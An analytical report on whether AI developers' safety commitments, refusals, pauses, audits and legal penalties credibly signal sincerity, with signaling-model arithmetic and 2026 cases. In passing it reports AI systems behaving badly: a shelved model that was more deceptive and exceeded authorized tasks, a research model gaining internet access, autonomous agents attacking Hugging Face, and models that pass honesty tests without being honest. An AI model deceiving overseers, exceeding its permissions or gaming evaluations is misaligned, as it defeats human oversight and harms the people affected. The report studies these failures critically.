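In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) names the two exceptions the company asked for, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth had threatened to cancel a $200 million contract, designate the company a supply chain risk and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Stands Firm Against Demands for Its Technology by the Pentagon*. Anthropic still refused, and on February 27 Hegseth announced he was ordering the designation.

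Losing the contract may have been the smaller part of the cost. Anthropic might never have received the full $200 million, which was a ceiling. But the designation would bar every defense contractor from using Anthropic's software, according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*, and officials had already asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude.

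A profit-driven developer could have had reasons to refuse as well. Amodei said that today's most advanced models are too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, and no company wants its product to kill the wrong people. Common Dreams reported that the refusal also won praise from Anthropic's employees and other technology experts, which could help the company keep researchers who are expensive to replace. Anthropic may also have doubted that the government would act. Amodei pointed out that officials were calling the company both a security risk and essential to national security. If a designation would cost the company 500 but seems only 20% likely, the expected cost is 100, so refusing is profitable if the reputation it earns is worth more than that.

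The Pentagon's account makes the refusal look more costly to copy. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. If so, a company that cared only about money could have dropped the two exceptions with little risk to its reputation and kept the contract. It would have refused only if it expected the publicity to be worth more than the lost business. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may see such costs differently from governments, so the Pentagon may have overestimated how much its threats would hurt the company.

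The refusal is harder to explain by profit than the restriction on Mythos Preview, because the threats were explicit and Anthropic had an easy way out. But it is mainly evidence about Anthropic's attitude to surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company could feel strongly about both and still take too many risks when training its next model.

### Shelving a model and pausing training

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. According to the report, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. A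 later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026).

The delay cost OpenAI some weeks of sales of a newer model. Outsiders can't tell how much money that was because they can't observe how many customers would have bought it.

A profit-driven developer might have shelved this model too. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that deceives them or does things they haven't authorized, and they might sue the supplier if the agent did damage. The shelving would be much stronger evidence of sincerity if customers would never have noticed the fault.

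OpenAI also paused training twice in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pauses probably delayed later models, but OpenAI could have used some of the idle computing power to serve customers.

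A factory owner will stop production after a serious accident with or without concern for the workers, because a second accident would be even more expensive. OpenAI's September pause is weak evidence of its motives for the same reason, since it followed a lapse in security. Still, a developer driven by profit might have closed the security gap and let unaffected training continue. Outsiders would need to know how much of the paused work was at risk to judge whether profit or concern for safety better explains the pause. Profit would be a much less likely explanation if a developer paused before any accident while competitors kept training. Developers have promised such pauses, but a promise requires them to give up far less than an actual pause would.

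### Safety that pays for itself

Part of the difficulty in all these cases is that safety can be profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models developers' incentives without any signaling. One developer supplies an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The AI model sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a canceled booking, and the agencies pay for them. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. A safer model saves the agencies money, so the developer can charge them more for it.

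Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. The developer may spend too little, because it must bargain for its share of what the agencies save. Let h be the developer's share of the bargaining power, and let ρ, between 0 and 1, measure how well its general safety data transfer to the agencies' tasks. If the agencies pay by subscription and do some safety training themselves, the developer collects only a fraction h^(1/(1 − ρ)) of the safety data that would be best for the industry. When h and ρ are both one half, that fraction is a quarter.

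In this model, a developer that cares only about profit still makes its product safer, so only spending beyond the profitable amount can distinguish a responsible developer from an insincere one. The profitable amount depends on who bears the harm. Tsoy's model covers common, lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. A developer has less commercial reason to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm people who aren't its customers, so work on such risks should reveal more about its motives than equally expensive work on rude or inaccurate answers.

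### Developers who don't know what works

In the signaling models, a company chooses between a real program and a cosmetic one. A coffee company knows whether it has paid its growers, but an AI developer may not know whether its training has made a model honest or only taught it to pass tests for honesty. As a result, a responsible developer can pay for what it believes is a real program and get a cosmetic one.

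If responsible developers' safety measures also fail often, a failure is only weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose half of developers are responsible and have safety measures that work 50% of the time, while the other half are profit-driven and have measures that work 20% of the time. A failure should then lower the estimated probability that a developer is responsible from 50% to only about 38%.

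Responsible and profit-driven developers may differ more in how hard they look for faults. A responsible developer that is unsure of its methods wants to find out where they fail. A profit-driven one has less reason to look, especially for faults customers wouldn't notice, because a known fault can delay a release or turn up in a lawsuit. A developer that reports serious problems in its own models may therefore deserve more trust than one that reports none, although its models may also just be worse.

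### Developers whose motives can change

Signaling models also assume that a type stays fixed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this assumption in a different setting, where the United States wants to assure other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper describes a "type shift" problem, in which a government is sincere today but its leaders or their aims later change, and a "power shift" problem, in which the gains from breaking a promise grow too large for today's penalties to deter it.

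A company's past sacrifices may not predict its later conduct. Founders leave, new shareholders arrive, and the people who refused a contract one year may not be in charge the next. The stakes can also grow. If a developer gave up $200 million in 2026, that is much weaker evidence of what it would do if a later model could earn it hundreds of billions. Reducible costs and tied hands may hold up better than past sacrifices because they can still affect a company's incentives after its leadership changes, but they also have to grow as the potential gains do.

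### Racing

Competition between developers can undermine the condition that all these signals depend on. Rosenstock cites an argument by Askell and colleagues that if responsible development costs anything extra, even well-meaning developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cutting corners whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody did. A responsible developer may then behave much like a profit-driven one because it can't afford not to.

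A responsible developer may also believe that the world is safer if it stays ahead of careless rivals. In the running example, each unit of spending cost the profit-driven company 1 and the responsible one a net 0.6. Suppose the same figures apply to delaying a model, but the responsible developer also puts the harm from losing ground to those rivals at 0.5 per unit. Its net cost per unit is now 1.1, which is higher than the profit-driven developer's 1. A delay of 100 units would be needed to deter an imitator, but the responsible developer would accept at most 91.

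In that case, no delay can separate the two types, and observers who rewarded long delays would reward the wrong developer. A profit-driven developer can also use the same argument as an excuse for never slowing down. A responsible developer with these beliefs would do better to choose signals that don't sacrifice its lead, such as paying for better security or sharing safety methods with competitors. To interpret a delay or its absence, observers have to know what the developer thinks its rivals would do with the extra time.

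## How well can outsiders check AI safety claims, and what does a false or broken one cost?

A safety claim that costs little to make can still be informative if outsiders usually catch false ones or if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. In the earlier model, imitation stops being profitable once the detection rate p reaches (R − k)/(R + F), and responsible companies stay in while the false-alarm rate f is at most (R − C)/(R + F). Nobody can measure p directly for AI developers, because that would require a list of false claims that included the undetected ones. But there is some evidence about what the available checks can detect, how often careful readers make mistakes, and what happens to developers that break their commitments.

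### Scores based on what companies publish

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

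The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. (The paper also gives 23%, because it counts Palantir as 0% in one place and 100% in another.) A company got a zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public evidence that it had kept the promise. But the companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and describing defenses in detail may help thieves. A score of about 17% could mean that one company in six protected its weights and published evidence of it, or that all of them protected their weights but only one in six published any evidence.

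Another reason some of the low scores are probably false alarms is that several of the companies mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Other companies automatically passed on watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated content because they had no audio or image models, which helped raise the average to 92%. The eight companies that did have such models averaged 84%.

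Companies did best on promises that were easy or profitable to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. All 16 got credit for joining a forum for sharing safety information because they belonged to a government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a government institute test their models directly, and only Google and Inflection published evidence that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority. Profit-driven companies would behave this way, but sincere ones might too, since the harder promises are also harder to document.

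Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 75.6%. If both made mistakes independently and equally often, each was wrong about 14% of the time. They then settled their disagreements by discussion, which should have removed some of the errors, but 14% is still a reasonable guess at f for one careful reader of public documents. That reader's p could be far below 86%, because the documents may be false.

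The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more kinds of evidence, including news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using evidence the institute had collected on 37 indicators by June 3. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

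The institute campaigns on the issue it is grading. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organized, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts share the institute's concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. If Mistral is right, part of its grade is a false alarm, but it had also published no safety framework and didn't answer the survey.

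The institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true. It can therefore use its index to catch a developer with a weak plan or one whose statements contradict its conduct. But the chance of detection, p, is close to zero for a developer that lies consistently about its internal practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study, but the agreement isn't strong confirmation because both rankings rely heavily on what the same companies published.

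Many investors don't feel able to judge developers either. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 27% thought they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and venture capitalists mostly back young companies, so the big investors in OpenAI or Anthropic may be better informed. But if the answers are typical, investors want to reward responsibility and can't recognize it, which leads to pooling.

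Papakonstantinou and colleagues also argue that publishing more can hurt an honest company. A developer that documents its model's weaknesses gives competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers information they can use against it, a risk that a developer avoids by publishing little. Candor may therefore cost a responsible developer more than a vague report costs an imitator, which would violate the single-crossing condition.

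### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can check much more if developers give them access to internal information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could they rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and when the paper appeared in January 2026, the best audits had reached only the lowest level.

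The timing of a check also affects what it can detect. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's autonomous agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

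In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now had this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

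In May, METR (2026) used private information to review one section of an Anthropic risk report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In a report published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version and calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the company's main indicators. Nobody could have calculated this figure from public documents. Anthropic's statement was accurate on that measure, but many readers would have imagined a much lower number. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

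The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment and independence.

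Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks that would be a mistake. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, METR shares a building with some of them, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. These are fair objections, and an accounting firm with such ties might have to turn down the job. But METR disclosed the ties itself and has since published a finding that made Anthropic's own statement look misleading.

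OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors | Six people for four months |
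| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these arrangements. Several researchers complained that the access falls well short of an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't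 on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programs exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

An employee who knows that a claim is false would be an assessor's best source, so these restrictions probably lower p considerably. Under further terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, and readers can draw their own conclusions, as buyers did when companies claimed to have no emissions figures. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.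 Mowshowitz welcomes the program, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't fulfill Altman's promise.

### Promises to pause

Developers' most demanding promises were to stop work under certain conditions. In 2023, Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

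Four leading developers have since weakened their safety promises, according to the Future of Life Institute. The third version of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also retreated from its own. One reviewer for the institute's index thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks at every company.

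Gallagher recounts Anthropic's reasons in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. But having a developer run the tests that decide whether it has to stop is a problem, because the more it would lose by keeping its promise, the stronger its reason to misread the results.

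Making a promise depend on competitors also makes it much easier to copy. Suppose a developer expects a 20% chance of having to pause, a pause would cost it 1,000, and the penalty for breaking its word is large enough to make it comply. An unconditional promise then costs 200 on average, so a profit-driven developer won't make it for a reputation worth 100. If the promise applies only when rivals pause too, and there is a 5% chance that they will, the average cost falls to 10, and even a profit-driven developer would make it.

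A responsible developer might want the condition too, because pausing alone could let careless competitors take the lead, so the retreat is weak evidence that Anthropic or the others were insincere when they made the original promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that each endorsement applies only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on the same verifiable terms. None of the three has offered to pause first or defined what would trigger a pause. The endorsements might help governments negotiate an agreement, but they reveal very little about the developers' motives.

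Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group The Midas Project, describes other promises that developers seem to have broken or stretched. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time, and said the rule didn't apply to a coding model. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics thought this classification required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI hadn't shown it had in place. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous, and no independent body could settle the question before the model's release.

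Outsiders noticed these cases mainly because the developers had published both the rule and the facts that seemed to break it. Outsiders may be quite good at noticing such cases when a developer publishes a lot, but a developer that wanted to avoid this scrutiny could publish less or write vaguer rules.

The developers don't appear to have suffered much for changing or breaking their promises. The Future of Life Institute criticized Anthropic's retreat but still gave it a C+, the same overall grade as in the previous edition and the best of any developer. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $20 billion soon after the change. There is no sign of a large loss of safety-minded customers, though demand for AI was growing so fast that a smaller loss would be hard to detect.

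Some employees have left over safety. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). A few prominent departures can hurt a company that depends on scarce researchers. But both resignations came months after the third version of Anthropic's policy, and neither was clearly a response to the weakened promises.

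### Fines, inquiries and lawsuits

Some laws now punish developers for false claims or broken promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should keep f low. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements that take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies that provide general-purpose models.

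The table compares the maximum fines with OpenAI's annualized revenue. That revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

| Law | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 11 to 32 minutes |
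| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

With revenue of $20 billion a year, Anthropic would take about 26 minutes to earn $1 million. The maximum European fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so it is a smaller share of current revenue for companies that are growing fast. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times that of a year earlier.

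American authorities are also using older consumer protection laws. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the claim also breaks a specific rule. It can order the company to stop, then fine it if it violates the order.

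State lawsuits are a more immediate threat. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. In November, California sued over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

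These are allegations, and the courts may reject them. But such cases can end in much larger penalties than SB 53 allows. A jury finding against Meta over children's safety came to $375 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. State consumer laws often set penalties per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one, so 150,000 violations could bring a penalty of $375 million. A lawsuit can also raise p, because the state's lawyers can demand internal documents that readers of a safety report would not see.

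### How much detection each penalty requires

Putting these penalties into the earlier conditions requires assuming values for the other terms. Suppose OpenAI's reputation for safety is worth 1% of its annual revenue, or $500 million, a convincing cosmetic safety program costs $25 million, and the net cost of a real one to a responsible developer is $300 million. These illustrative figures have the same proportions as those in the running example. Because nobody knows what the reputation is worth, the table also gives the detection rate for a smaller and a larger reward.

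| Penalty | p needed, reward of $100 million | p needed, reward of $500 million | p needed, reward of $2.5 billion | Highest f, reward of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53) | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| $3 million (RAISE Act, later violation) | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| $375 million (jury finding against Meta) | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| $1.5 billion (3% of OpenAI's revenue) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

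The fines in California and New York barely change the detection rate needed to deter imitators. With a reward of $500 million, that rate is 0.95 without any fine, and a $1 million fine lowers it by about 0.002. A regulator that caught half of all false claims would need a penalty of $450 million to deter imitators, equal to the maximum fines for 450 separate violations of SB 53.

The European fine could make a difference. If OpenAI's turnover in the previous year was a third of its current revenue, the maximum fine would be $500 million instead of $1.5 billion, and the detection rate needed would rise from 0.24 to 0.48. Embedded assessors with wide access might achieve that rate, but someone who reads only public documents probably couldn't. If that reader caught one false claim in ten, the penalty would have to be $4.25 billion, or 8.5% of OpenAI's revenue.

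Large fines also require accurate regulators. Suppose a regulator wrongly fails 14% of real programs, the estimated error rate for each of Wang and colleagues' scorers. A responsible developer would then drop out if the penalty exceeded about $930 million. Below that level, the regulator would have to catch at least a third of false claims to deter imitators. A fine of $1.5 billion would drive out the responsible developer, so the Commission would do better to impose less than the maximum or demand stronger proof.

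These figures hold only if a developer loses its whole reputation reward when caught. Anthropic's unchanged grade suggests observers may be more forgiving, at least about a promise a company weakens openly. If a developer keeps the full reward after getting caught, only the penalty can deter it. With a reward of $500 million, a fine of $1.5 billion would then deter false claims only if the detection rate were at least 0.32, instead of 0.24. A penalty of $375 million wouldn't be enough even if the regulator caught every false claim.

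Higher fines could also lead developers to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the framework, because doing so is easy. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that leaving the content of such frameworks to developers is a strength of SB 53, since the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to specify the best practices. Gallagher agrees that lawmakers shouldn't write the technical standards but doesn't want developers to write them either. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator supervises it, and Gallagher would like something similar for AI.
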